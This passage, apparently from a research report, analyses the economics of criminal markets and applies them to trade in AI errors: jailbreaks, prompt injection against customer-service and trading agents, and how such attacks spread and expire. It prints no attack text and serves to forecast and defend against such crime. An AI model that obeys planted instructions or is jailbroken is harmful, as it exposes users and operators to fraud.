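2. Criminals can't tell in advance who will fall for an attack or has money they can take, and find out only by attacking.
3. They pay for the failures as well as the successes, so an attack has to be profitable on average across everyone they attack.
4. Any one careless habit is fairly rare, and turning it into money usually depends on other conditions that are also rare.

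It follows that many attacks lose money even though some of the possible victims would be profitable.

Their main example is someone who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1 per cent of people do this, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. The attack then opens one account in a million. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account holds $100, each criminal makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. The dog owner is safe because too few other people make the same mistake for the attack to be profitable.

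The conclusion follows from the premises, but the low rate of harm is only weak evidence for them. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that the rate could be low largely because banks block or reverse fraudulent transfers.

A widely copied AI system undermines two of these premises. Criminals can often test the same product themselves to find out whether an agent makes an error, without attacking a million strangers. The weakness may also be common, because every copy of the system may have it. If everyone in the dog example had the same weak password, criminals who knew it would need only the username, and the attack would open one account in 100 instead of one in a million.

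In tests, attacks on AI systems have succeeded far more often than spam. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) measured attempts to manipulate AI customer-service agents for profit. Attacks on airline support succeeded most often, at a rate of about 56 per cent, roughly seven million times the rate for Storm's pharmacy emails. The comparison favors the AI attack, because the researchers scored how well each manipulation worked, while Kanich and colleagues counted people who tried to pay.

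Even when agents are identical, a criminal still has to profit on average, because the people and companies using them differ. Some let the agent make payments, while others only let it read. Many agents will never come across the criminal's text. Suppose that an error works every time, but only 1 per cent of agents can pay without approval and only 1 per cent of those read the text. The chance of success is then 1 in 10,000, which is the break-even point in the worked example.

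Trading agents show both the advantage of a copied target and its limits. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) fed false news to simulated share-trading agents, mostly using an older, small model. One post could reach every agent that read the same news feed, so reaching another victim would cost almost nothing. Each false story led an agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. That $16,000 is not v, because it goes into the stock market and not to the attacker, who would gain only from a change in the share price.

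Florêncio and Herley's argument therefore still holds as a rule about averages, but it is much less reassuring. Careless people are partly safe because they are careless in different ways, and users of the same AI system lose some of that protection.

### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Herley's other argument concerns the cost of pursuing poor targets. In a familiar email fraud, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, notes that 51 per cent of the emails in one online collection mentioned Nigeria, and another 34 per cent mentioned other West African countries. This seems foolish, since many people associate Nigeria with exactly this fraud. Herley argues that it can be profitable:

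1. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence that takes up the scammer's time.
2. Very few people will go all the way to sending money.
3. The scammer can't see who those people are, and wastes time on everyone who backs out.
4. An absurd story puts off sceptical people more than it puts off those likely to pay.

An absurd story can therefore earn more than a plausible one, even though it attracts fewer replies and loses some people who would have paid. Whether it does depends on the cost of handling a reply, as the invented figures below show. The figures assume that each victim pays $1,000.

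| Story | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit at $20 a reply | Profit at 5 cents a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $9,950 |
| Absurd | 100 | 5 | $3,000 | $4,995 |

Herley did not compare the earnings of differently worded emails, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Scammers may mention Nigeria simply because they copy older emails. The general point about poor targets is stronger because it follows from arithmetic. In one of Herley's examples, when the share of people worth attacking falls tenfold, a profit-seeking criminal finds about 24 times fewer victims. The criminal must be choosier to avoid wasting money, and so misses more of the remaining victims.

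AI tools weaken the first premise even when the victims are people. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), separates attacks whose cost barely rises with the number of targets from attacks that need effort for each one. In slides on that paper, Roitzsch (2010) compares the two using Storm's pharmacy campaign, which brought in about $2,800 from about 350 million emails. That money would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of only 386 people.

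A language model can now do some of that work for cents. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of writing a tailored fraudulent email at $0.002 to $0.004, although the prices and message lengths it quotes suggest about a cent. At one cent each, $2,800 would buy 280,000 tailored emails. That is still far fewer than 350 million, but a criminal no longer has to choose between a few hundred researched targets and a mass mailing.

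Studying a victim after a break-in has become cheaper too. Carlini and colleagues used language models to search half a million emails from 150 Enron employees. The cheapest models they priced cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, or 40 to 67 cents a person. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50, but a language model found about twice as many passwords. Using the language model pays only if the additional passwords are worth more than the extra expense. Carlini and colleagues expect falling model prices to make more such attacks profitable.

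When the target is an AI agent, there may be no correspondence. The agent reads the planted text and either acts on it or doesn't. Herley points out that if attempts cost nothing, a criminal should attack everyone. His explanation for the absurd story therefore doesn't carry over to cheap, automated attacks on agents, because the criminal would have no reason to put off unlikely targets.

The same reasoning does apply to AI systems that are expensive to approach, such as those that decide insurance claims. The criminal still has to avoid poor targets, which are now companies whose systems don't make the error rather than people who aren't gullible. Knowing which company uses which model would be valuable for the same reason that a list of likely victims is valuable to a scammer.

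Copying also makes those targets easier to find, because a larger share of companies will have the same weakness. In another of Herley's examples, many people share one weakness that a criminal can exploit. Dividing the same people among 20 different weaknesses cuts the number of victims by a factor of 17. That factor depends on the numbers Herley chose, but companies that replace 20 different systems with one shared model make the opposite change.

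## Predicting which jobs will be sold as services

Someone who discovers how to exploit an AI system's errors can earn more by selling the method to twenty criminals than by using it alone, but a working attack is only one part of a fraud. For each of the other parts, forecasters have to estimate whether the buyers will pay a specialist or do the work themselves.

A forecaster can start by listing every step between finding the error and spending the money. A step counts as a separate job if a stranger could use its result without knowing how it was produced. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) divides eight kinds of online crime in this way. It identifies four common stages (building the tools, reaching victims, taking over a computer or account, and cashing out) and splits them into 13 smaller components. In a bank fraud, for example, one person might write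 the malicious program, another spread it by email, a third control the victim's banking session, and a fourth withdraw the money.

### When a criminal buys instead of making

Van Wegberg and colleagues use transaction cost economics, a theory of why firms buy some things and make others. Doing a job alone takes time and skill, while buying it means paying the price, finding a seller, checking the goods and coping with cheats. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the choice depends largely on how specific a product is to one buyer or one seller. A disappointed customer can easily replace a standard product, but customised work makes the two sides depend on each other, so either can take advantage of the other. Legitimate firms protect themselves with contracts and courts. Criminals can't sue, so the theory predicts that they will get customised work from people they know or do it themselves.

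Four questions follow for each job:

1. Is the output standard, so that one supplier can replace another?
2. Can the buyer check its quality cheaply, before paying or soon afterwards?
3. Do enough criminals need it to keep a specialist in business?
4. Can strangers trade it without trusting each other with much money or a valuable secret?

If the answers are yes, a market is possible, but criminals must still find buying the service cheaper than doing the job themselves. The owners of the Storm botnet apparently did not find it cheaper. The older trades show how each condition works in practice.

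### Infected computers by the thousand

A pay-per-install service infects computers and puts its customers' programs on them. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four such services with programs that imitated the services' own software and collected the files customers had paid to install. In six months, these programs downloaded more than a million files, 9,153 of them distinct.

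The product was highly standardized. A customer chose a country and a number of computers, handed over a program and paid for each new installation. A thousand computers cost $7 to $8 in the least popular countries, mostly in Asia, and $100 to $180 in the United States or Britain. At least 12 of the 20 most common families of malware (malicious software) spread through these services. Of the 20 families that the researchers downloaded most often, seven came from more than one service. Three of those seven were kits with many separate owners, who may each have used a different service, but the other four suggest that customers could switch suppliers.

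Customers could count installations, but they couldn't tell whether the seller had also installed other criminals' programs on the same computers. Caballero and colleagues saw services do this. The seller earns more from each additional program, but each one also makes the computer's owner more likely to notice and remove them all, which makes every customer's purchase worse. A buyer of AI attacks could face the same problem, since they can easily check that an attack works today but not how many other people have bought it.

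### Exploit kits and the visitors they need

Exploit kits let one technical team serve many different crimes. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) examined about 77,000 web addresses that infected visitors' browsers. The Blackhole kit accounted for 29 per cent of them. Criminals used it to spread nine of the 17 most popular malware families in the study, including password stealers and fake anti-virus software.

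Some sellers licensed their kits, and the price of one, Phoenix, rose from $400 in 2009 to $2,200 by 2012. A Blackhole server rented for up to $500 a month, including web addresses and updates. The addresses used to carry out the infections lasted a median of only two and a half hours, so a customer who owned just the software would have had to keep replacing them.

The customer still needed visitors, which other criminals sold separately. Traffic services paid website owners between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visits. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggest that it infected 9 to 14 per cent of visitors, so $3 would buy 90 to 140 infected computers. A pay-per-install service could sell that many for $9 to $25 in the United States or Britain, but for only about $1 in the cheapest countries. These prices come from different years and sellers, so the margin is only approximate, but it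 helps explain why some middlemen bought visits, used a kit to infect the visitors' computers and sold the infections.

### Human labour against software

CAPTCHA solving is the clearest example of a service whose quality buyers can check, since a website immediately accepts or rejects each answer. Krebs on Security (2010) described a service called Captchabot that charged $1 per thousand puzzles, claimed a success rate of at least 80 per cent and billed only for correct answers.

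For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested Captchabot and seven rivals for up to five months. About 13 per cent of Captchabot's answers were wrong, which supports its claim, but it failed to answer a fifth of the requests. Most of the other services were about as accurate. Their prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and the most expensive service made only slightly fewer mistakes than the cheapest.

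Because the product was standard, sellers struggled to keep prices high. One program for creating accounts in bulk came with a solving service that charged over $20 per thousand puzzles. An independent programmer then wrote an add-on that sent the puzzles to a service charging $2 per thousand. Employers also moved the work from Eastern Europe to poorer countries in Asia. Workers' typical pay for solving a thousand puzzles fell from as much as $10 in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010.

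Motoyama and colleagues also worked out when a solving service should replace its workers with software. Suppose that a program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30 per cent of the puzzles it tries, while workers charge 50 cents per thousand correct answers. The program becomes cheaper only after it has solved 20 million puzzles, which takes more than 65 million attempts. Websites could change their puzzles long before then. The owner of one service told the researchers he had tried software, but that it stopped working too quickly to be worthwhile. A tool built around a single AI error could also stop working too soon, so suppliers whose work remains useful after a fix have an advantage.

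### Fake accounts and dishonest sellers

A market can survive a lot of cheating if each purchase is small. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants, with Twitter's permission. The merchants filled 70 per cent of orders within a day, and some offered to replace faulty accounts for 48 hours after the sale.

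Eight of the merchants tried to sell the researchers the same accounts more than once, and one offered the same thousand accounts three times. Merchants also resold 6 per cent of the accounts to other people, typically within five days. An ordinary buyer could have prevented some of this by changing the passwords, which the researchers deliberately did not do. Even without that precaution, losing 6 per cent of the accounts would only raise the median price from 4 cents to about 4.3 cents per account kept.

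Accounts cost between 1 and 20 cents each in this study, or $1 to $20 per hundred. The 2015 survey by Thomas and colleagues gives $1 to $20 per thousand, which is probably a unit error. At 20 cents each, the handbag seller's $60 commission would buy 300 accounts, not 3,000.

Larger purchases call for more protection. In some markets, a third party holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. On some forums, according to Thomas and colleagues, trusted reviewers test new products and report to other members. New members may also have to give references or be interviewed. These checks reduce fraud but can't make dealing with strangers safe, since police officers have passed them and taken over whole forums.

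### From selling a copy to selling a subscription

Makers of malware need to know whether anti-virus products will detect it. Free online scanners often pass files on to anti-virus companies, so criminals have sold private scanning as a service. Malware has to be retested often, because the average family that Caballero and colleagues tracked changed its files at least every 11 days, and one did so more than twice a day. But testing did not always become a separate trade. The pay-per-install services tested their own software and often left customers to disguise theirs. A customer who uses an outside tester also has to reveal a valuable secret, with no way to check that the tester keeps it.

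A phishing kit contains a copy of a real login page and the code that collects what victims type into it. The buyer of an ordinary kit has to put it on a website and start again when somebody blocks the site, and the seller risks losing sales because any buyer can pass on a copy. Phishing as a service addresses both problems because the seller keeps the software, charges a subscription, and supplies the pages and often the hosting.

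*Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar change in the market for the Zeus banking malware. Zeus appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. When its source code leaked, the market for copies disappeared, but many customers still didn't want to set up and maintain the malware themselves. They paid people with moderate skills a monthly fee to do it for them.

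### What was really for sale

Van Wegberg and colleagues tested whether every part of a crime eventually becomes a service, as these successful trades might suggest. They studied trade on eight anonymous online markets between June 2011 and May 2017: Silk Road, Silk Road 2, AlphaBay, Agora, Evolution, Hydra, Pandora and Black Market Reloaded. Such markets are good places to look for standard products, because buyers and sellers don't know each other.

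The researchers excluded drug listings and used software to sort about 44,000 others. They labelled 1,500 by hand to train the software, which classified about three-quarters of listings correctly. They counted each customer review as one sale, which probably underestimates total sales because not every buyer leaves a review. Just under a third of the listings offered something another criminal could use in a business.

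| Component | Listings | Minimum revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,000 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | $286,000 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,000 |
| Phone services | 261 | $75,000 |
| Malware | 310 | $58,000 |
| Botnets | 125 | $47,000 |
| Exploits for software flaws | 115 | $18,000 |
| Remote-access tools | 105 | $16,000 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $13,000 |
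| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 |

Cash-out accounted for 93 per cent of the $8.5 million total. Sales of the other nine components totalled about $610,000 over six years. Monthly sales outside cash-out tripled between 2013 and 2017, but only from about $5,000 to $15,000. Sellers also earned around $7 million from products for personal use, such as fake documents, guides and a few stolen Netflix accounts.

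The researchers found no sellers for three components: malicious JavaScript, code that alters a bank's web page in the victim's browser, and customer support for victims. Support matters in ransomware, for instance, where criminals lock a victim's files and may have to explain how to pay.

The cash-out figure overstates the trade in services. The best-selling products in that category were card details, which are often stolen goods that the buyer still has to turn into money. Some of the other listings were guides, which teach buyers to do the job themselves.

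Low revenue doesn't prove that the other components were unimportant, since a lucrative crime can depend on a cheap tool. Van Wegberg and colleagues make a better argument, based on ransomware. The FBI put ransomware's takings at over $1 billion in 2016, and the main parts of a ransomware business seemed to be for sale. If newcomers could buy and combine these parts, that much money should have attracted many more buyers. But the researchers recorded only 2,446 reviews for malware of all kinds in six years, so they infer that some essential parts remained hard to buy.

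The anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied were a poor place to find subscriptions, affiliate programmes and sellers who didn't use English, so the study leaves out much of the trade in exploit kits and infected computers. For example, they found no code for altering bank pages in their listings, although the Zeus community had a market in configuration files, some of which did this. A component's absence from an anonymous market is therefore good evidence that it is not a standard product, but criminals may still sell it elsewhere. The study is still strong evidence against the claim that everything becomes a service, because three of the 13 components had no sellers and only one had large sales.

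### Who would do what in a trade in AI errors

A trade in AI errors could involve seven jobs. The table gives a forecast for each, based on the older trades.

| Job | Standard | Easy to check | Many buyers | Safe with strangers | Separate trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder, who discovers the error | No | No | No | No | Mostly in private deals |
| Packager, who makes it usable by others | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Likely |
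| Tester, who checks that it still works | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Unlikely |
| Supplier of accounts or web traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| Operator, who runs the fraud | No | Partly | No | Partly | Only on commission |
| Cash-out specialist | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Very likely |
| Guarantor, who protects buyers and sellers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Usually part of a forum or market |

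Finders have trouble selling to strangers because a buyer wants to see the attack before paying, but may not need to pay after seeing it. The finder can demonstrate it on a product the buyer chooses, though that won't show how long the attack will keep working. The exploits on the anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied were mostly ordinary, with a median revenue of about $16 per listing, and the researchers expected rare ones to be sold privately. Finders of valuable AI errors will probably sell privately too, enter a legal competition, or become packagers themselves. Criminals don't need a finder for errors that are easy to discover, such as invented package names.

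Packagers have better prospects, and the contestant whose near-identical attacks worked on nine models had already done most of a packager's job. But an attack on an AI system may be only a few lines of text, which a customer can copy even more easily than Zeus. So packagers will probably keep the text on their own servers and rent out a service that carries out the attack. This only delays copying, because rivals and defenders can also see any text that an agent reads on a public page. Customers would soon be paying mainly for new attacks to replace those that stop working.

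Testing will probably remain part of the packager's job, because an independent tester would have to see the attack and could steal it. A tester could more safely sell information that can be gathered without seeing a client's attack, such as which companies use which model.

Suppliers of accounts and traffic need to learn very little about AI, because they already sell what an attacker needs to reach an AI product, such as chatbot accounts, or to draw visitors to a page. Visits from agents would be harder to sell than visits from people, because a buyer can count visits but can't easily tell which came from an agent that can spend money.

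The operator chooses the victims and combines what the other suppliers provide. This job generates the profit, so other criminals have little reason to buy it as a service. They might instead recruit operators on commission, as spam affiliate programmes did. This works best when the recruiter receives the victims' payments, because otherwise the recruiter has to trust the operator to report them honestly.

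Cash-out is risky to entrust to strangers, because the specialist handles the money and can keep it. It will probably still be a separate trade, because many kinds of crime need it and the work has little to do with how the money was obtained. Since demand is strong, criminals have a reason to accept some theft or pay a guarantor for protection. Existing forums and markets can also provide escrow for AI attacks, although their reviewers may need new skills to judge whether an attack is reliable.

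The division of work will also vary with the kind of error. A criminal who registers package names that AI systems invent may need little outside help until they have something to sell. Insurance fraud is likely to stay within a small group, because each insurer has its own procedures and failed claims leave records. Refund fraud may fall in between. The markets Van Wegberg studied carried guides to obtaining refunds from Amazon, so sellers might offer instructions for exploiting a lenient AI system even if nobody offers to make the claims for buyers.

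### The work of keeping a service running

When a supplier rents out an attack, it takes on work the customer would otherwise do. Collier and colleagues studied this work through 11 interviews with people who ran booters, which are services that knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. They also searched an archive of 25 forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious support and maintenance. They answered customers, dealt with payment problems, looked after servers and found new hosting when a company banned them.

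Few competent people were willing to manage the servers. When one left, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and its customers. Forums had similar problems with moderators, who often worked for nothing or around $20 a month. People doing this work learned few advanced skills and gained little status among those who admired clever hacking. A follow-up article, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, reports that people leave cybercrime through burnout far more often than through the justice system.

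Eleven interviews about one kind of service can't show how common burnout is elsewhere, and better-paid suppliers may tolerate more boredom. But selling AI errors would involve much the same work. A packager would also have to retest every attack when a developer changes a model, then replace those that fail before customers ask for refunds. Small suppliers would find this difficult, so the trade may come to depend on a few larger ones.

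AI agents could reduce suppliers' tedious work by answering customers, watching servers and repeating routine tests. If they do this reliably, fewer suppliers will quit out of boredom. Suppliers would still need hosting companies that will tolerate them and people who can find new attacks.

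## Predicting how knowledge of an error spreads

After someone finds a profitable AI error, a forecaster needs to estimate who else will learn of it and how soon. The finder can use the error secretly, sell it to one or a few buyers, sell it to anyone who pays, or give it away.

### Use it, sell it or give it away

*Attributing Hacks* (2016), a study of attacks on websites, describes how knowledge of a flaw typically spreads. A skilled hacker who finds a flaw keeps it secret while there are plenty of vulnerable sites to attack. When these run short, the hacker sells the flaw or publishes it to gain a reputation. Toolmakers then add it to popular kits, which novices use against the remaining sites. The study presents this account as background, not as a finding, but it makes economic sense because the hacker loses little by sharing a flaw once few victims remain.

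A finder may also stop keeping an error secret because the error won't last. In the earlier worked example, each attacker made 10,000 attempts and earned $400 a day. Suppose the developer will release a new model without the error on a date the finder can guess, but will fix the error sooner if attackers make a total of a million attempts. Careless buyers, who boast about the error or use it clumsily, expose it after only 250,000 attempts.

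| Days until the new model | Finder alone earns | Twenty careful buyers earn | Twenty careless buyers earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 30 | $12,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $4,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

The finder could charge the buyers at most their combined earnings. If the new model is 100 days away, the finder gains nothing by selling. If it is 30 days away, careful buyers could pay more than three times what the finder would earn alone, because they would use up the million attempts in five days. With careless buyers, selling makes sense only if the new model is less than 25 days away.

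Selling to a single buyer means giving up other sales, usually in return for a higher price. In *Dark Deals* (2024), Pavlovskaia and Belousov examined 414 adverts from people buying or selling exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of software flaws. They report that exclusive sales usually cost more, and that a flaw known to one buyer is less likely to be fixed quickly. Exploits on general sale are cheaper because wider use makes detection more likely. For one kind of Windows exploit, sellers asked $60,000 to $250,000 while the flaw was secret and $500 to $10,000 once it was public.

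The choice also depends on the kind of error. Only one person can register a package name that AI models invent, so a finder has no reason to reveal the name before registering it. Many criminals can use the same prompt injection template at once, so it is better suited to sale. A finder who wants a reputation more than money may publish either, and a free release can also attract customers for the finder's next product.

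### How strangers come to trust each other

Escrow and trusted reviewers help strangers trade, but some forums also screen applicants and police sales. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) describes a prominent Russian-language forum that took about six months to join. Administrators wanted proof that applicants were already active on related forums. They also punished cheats, and blocked one member from selling a Windows exploit for $3,000 because it was about to become public.

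Only 18 per cent of sellers on this forum published their first product on the day they registered, and about a third had been members for at least a year before they did. An old account discourages cheating, because its owner would need months to build another.

Buyers could also check part of what a seller claimed, because many sellers identified a flaw by its number in a public catalogue that described what the flaw allowed an attacker to do. In a small sample, Allodi found evidence of trade for five of the nine adverts that gave catalogue numbers, but for only one of the five that did not describe the flaw. Most errors in AI models have no such number, so sellers have to either describe the error, which may reveal enough for buyers to use it without paying, or ask buyers to trust them.

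Much of the material that forum members share is instructions rather than software. A tutorial teaches a skill, while a "method" is a recipe for making money. Hughes and colleagues found many methods for using chatbots in fraud and small money-making schemes, including a step-by-step guide to producing and selling e-books. Methods can spread knowledge of an error quickly because readers need no special tools. Buyers also can't give back what they have read, and they can easily pass it on.

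Forum members are often suspicious of such products. One complained that many courses were outdated or overpriced. Another argued that the few who succeed would never draw attention to their work, while some who fail become gurus and pretend to be successful. If they are right, many of the methods sold openly have stopped making money or never made any.

### Why open markets attract cheats

Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, turn this suspicion into a general argument against open criminal markets. They ask why anyone would sell a stolen card number for 50 cents if it gave access to $2,000. They answer with the economist George Akerlof's work on the used car market, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't.

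Suppose that stolen goods are worth between $0 and $100 to their sellers, with every value equally common, and that each item is worth 50% more to buyers. At a price of $80, only sellers who value their goods at less than $80 will sell. Those goods are worth an average of $40 to the sellers and $60 to the buyers, so buyers who can't tell the goods apart refuse to pay $80. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every item is worth more to a buyer than to its seller.

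Criminal markets also have sellers who take the money and deliver nothing. Herley and Florêncio compare them to a tax on every purchase. In their example, a card number sells for $3.50 and a working one yields $35. If buyers expect to double their money, four out of five cards on sale must be worthless. Cheating could therefore explain low prices, though they chose these figures only for illustration. The cost of cashing out could also explain part of the gap between a card's price and its yield.

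Criminals can avoid this tax by dealing repeatedly with partners they know. Herley and Florêncio therefore expect two tiers, in which organised groups make most of the money in private, while newcomers, cheats and people selling things that are easy to get but hard to turn into cash use the open market. They support this with earlier studies of open chat channels. In one, 22 per cent of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic test that every real card number passes. None of the studies they reviewed had confirmed a sale.

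Cova, Kruegel and Vigna (2008), in *There is No Free Phish*, found that many free phishing kits were built to cheat the phishers who used them. They ran the kits on an isolated server, filled in the fake login pages and recorded where the kits sent the information. Of 353 kits from download sites, 129 secretly sent it to an address other than the one the phisher had set, as did 61 of 150 kits found on live phishing sites.

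A kit's author can therefore profit from giving it away. Other people find the servers, attract the victims and take most of the risk, while the author receives a copy of the stolen data. Twenty of the kits on live sites sent data to hidden addresses that also appeared in the free downloads, which suggests that many phishers never noticed the copying. Such cheating does not stop a product from spreading or protect the victims' passwords, and it may encourage authors to release more kits.

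### How well later forums worked

Herley and Florêncio's argument is strongest for markets that anyone can join and where cheats can return under new names. The Russian-language forum had entry checks, punishments and escrow, so by their theory it should have had less cheating. Thomas and colleagues bought fake accounts from merchants who delivered most orders promptly, which shows that open criminal markets can work for some goods.

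It is harder to say how well they work. Allodi bought nothing and left out sellers whom other members had reported as cheats, so the study can't show how often buyers lost their money. Pavlovskaia and Belousov found that most exploit sellers accepted payment only through escrow and that forum members openly questioned doubtful offers. Their paper also describes false claims and exploits that didn't work. About 57 per cent of the sellers appeared only once, so they had little reputation to lose.

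The trade in criminal AI products looks more like the market Herley and Florêncio describe. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* covers a study of 163 discussions on 21 forums from January to July 2025. Many products simply combined access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak. Services often disappeared quickly, customers argued about quality, and some feared sellers were recording their activity or stealing their data. Hughes and colleagues saw more fake offers of access to Claude in 2026.

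Even with escrow, a buyer can't know how many other people have an attack or how long it will last. The buyer also has reason to wonder why the finder is selling, since finders gain most from a sale when they expect a fix. Open forums are therefore likely to offer cheap, short-lived errors and many fakes, while the best errors stay private.

### How long criminals keep using old exploits

Software exploits offer the best evidence of what happens after a sale. Allodi studied 89 exploits, targeting 57 flaws, that sellers offered on a Russian-language forum between 2010 and 2017. Most individual exploits cost between $150 and $8,000. To see which ones criminals used, Allodi compared them with records of mass attacks from the security company Symantec.

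Of the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, 66 appeared in those records. Allodi estimates that an exploit package with twice as many replies on the forum had about twice the odds of appearing there, and one that cost twice as much had about half the odds. These estimates are imprecise because only 12 of the exploits did not appear. Criminals may also discuss an exploit more because they are already using it. But the results fit the idea that a high price limits how many criminals get an exploit.

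Half of the exploits first appeared on the forum more than 93 days after the flaw they targeted became public, although sellers became faster over the years. Some exploits were first sold separately and later included in rented exploit kits.

Allodi's figures imply that doubling an exploit's age cut its price by about 60 per cent for Java, but by only about 5 per cent for Microsoft software. The Java figure comes from just five exploits. A plausible reason for the difference is that Microsoft's customers were slower to install patches, so old exploits still worked against them.

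Exploits now seem to spread faster. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a 2023 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency that describes how criminals study patches for critical flaws to work out what was wrong. An exploit is usually widely available on criminal forums within a week of the patch, but a tenth of devices may still be unpatched four months later.

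Those unrepaired devices help explain why criminals reuse old exploits for so long. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, analysed attacks on more than a million computers and found that attackers typically used an exploit for two years before replacing it. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) gives a similar figure of about 600 days. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, attribute the delay to the high cost of developing an exploit. A criminal who attacks in bulk has little reason to pay for a new exploit while the old one still reaches enough victims.

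An exploit can therefore spread in a week and remain useful for years. This is much less likely for an error in a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls. When the developer changes the model or its filters, every customer using that version gets the change at once, so criminals can't keep attacking customers who are slow to update.

### The lifetime of shared jailbreaks

People have shared jailbreaks more openly than any other kind of AI error. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources and counted 803 accounts that had created or shared them. Twenty-eight of these accounts worked on an average of nine prompts each over more than 100 days, so somebody was often ready to improve a prompt when it stopped working.

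Some of these prompts succeeded 95 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the leading models. People had been sharing the oldest of the most effective prompts online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time.

By late 2024, jailbreaks for hosted models had become harder to find. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum members told one another that the ones they found usually worked for only a few days or a week. In 2026 the jailbreaks on the forums were more elaborate, which suggests that simple ones no longer worked well.

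The eight-month figure is the time that one unusually durable prompt spent online, while the one-week figure is forum members' impression of how long jailbreaks usually work, so the two are not directly comparable. Developers can also read open forums and fix what they find there. Jailbreaks that people keep secret may last far longer, and studies of public posts would miss them. The evidence therefore supports a short life for jailbreaks that people share openly, but it is little help in estimating how long a careful finder could use one alone.

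If an error lasted only a week, there would be little room to trade it. In the worked example, a buyer who paid $3,000 for an error needed seven and a half days to break even, so would lose money. Sellers would have to charge less or promise a steady supply of replacements. Buyers would also have to learn of each new jailbreak within a day or two, which favours subscriptions and private chat groups over long forum discussions.

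Errors in open-weight models don't expire in this way, because the developer can't change downloaded copies. Hughes and colleagues, who describe these models as "frozen in time", found that forum members had turned to sharing well-known jailbreaks for them. However, the models were slower and less capable than hosted ones and needed expensive hardware.

People who find a jailbreak for an open-weight model have little reason to keep it secret, since alerting the developer won't stop it from working. They are also unlikely to be able to charge for it for long, because any buyer can share a copy that will keep working. These jailbreaks will therefore tend to become free, so they may earn sellers almost nothing while still helping a great many criminals.

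Secrecy matters again when the victim is the one running the open-weight model. A company that runs its customer-service agent on a downloaded model can replace the model, restrict what the agent may do or add a filter, so an attacker who wants to keep exploiting it has to avoid being noticed. Even after one company fixes the problem, the attack may still work on every other company that keeps the old version, much as old exploits work on unpatched computers.

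### Signs that an error is spreading

If nobody mentions an error on criminal forums, it may be undiscovered, or its finder may be profiting from it alone or selling it privately. Analysts therefore also need evidence from the companies under attack, such as unusual refunds or bursts of new accounts. Once an error reaches the forums, analysts can track prices, complaints, free releases and requests for replacements.

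A rising price for working jailbreaks suggests they are becoming scarce. Hughes and colleagues propose using the prices of services that make forbidden images to measure how well guardrails work. A falling price is harder to interpret because it may mean that many sellers have the same error, that buyers expect a fix, or that nobody wants the product. The terms of sale can also help. A seller who first wanted one exclusive buyer but now sells to anyone has probably finished using the error or expects it to stop working soon.

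Asking prices can also be unrealistic. In May 2024 a seller wanted $1.8 million for a Microsoft Outlook exploit, though earlier ones had been offered for up to $300,000. Pavlovskaia and Belousov report that forum members doubted anyone would pay that much.

Adverts are useful mainly for following a trend. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist who co-wrote the study that Help Net Security covered, suggests tracking the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI. Sellers are unlikely to hide this because they think it attracts customers. Dupont adds that advertising does not prove that criminals use the products.

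Complaints are better evidence of use, since they usually come from people who have tried the product. If customers of several unrelated sellers report on the same day that a method has failed, the developer has probably fixed the error. If all the complaints come from one seller's customers, the seller more likely cheated them.

A free release often means that an error has stopped making money for its sellers. Hughes and colleagues found that people give away scripts and methods once these have become much less effective. Defenders still have reason to be careful, because the number of attacks may rise as people who would never have paid try the method. The release may also contain a hidden way to steal from its users, as many free phishing kits did.

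Requests for replacements are probably the best sign of real demand, because people seldom ask for one unless they were using the original. If those requests go unanswered for months, the developer's fix has probably held. If someone posts a new version within days of every fix, the developer is blocking individual attacks without removing the weakness behind them.

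## Estimating how large the exploitation can grow

Many criminals can know about an AI error and still make little money from it. Software can multiply their attempts cheaply, but they also need victims, ways to cash out and defenders who fail to stop them. To estimate how large the trade can grow, a forecaster has to work out which of these will limit it first.

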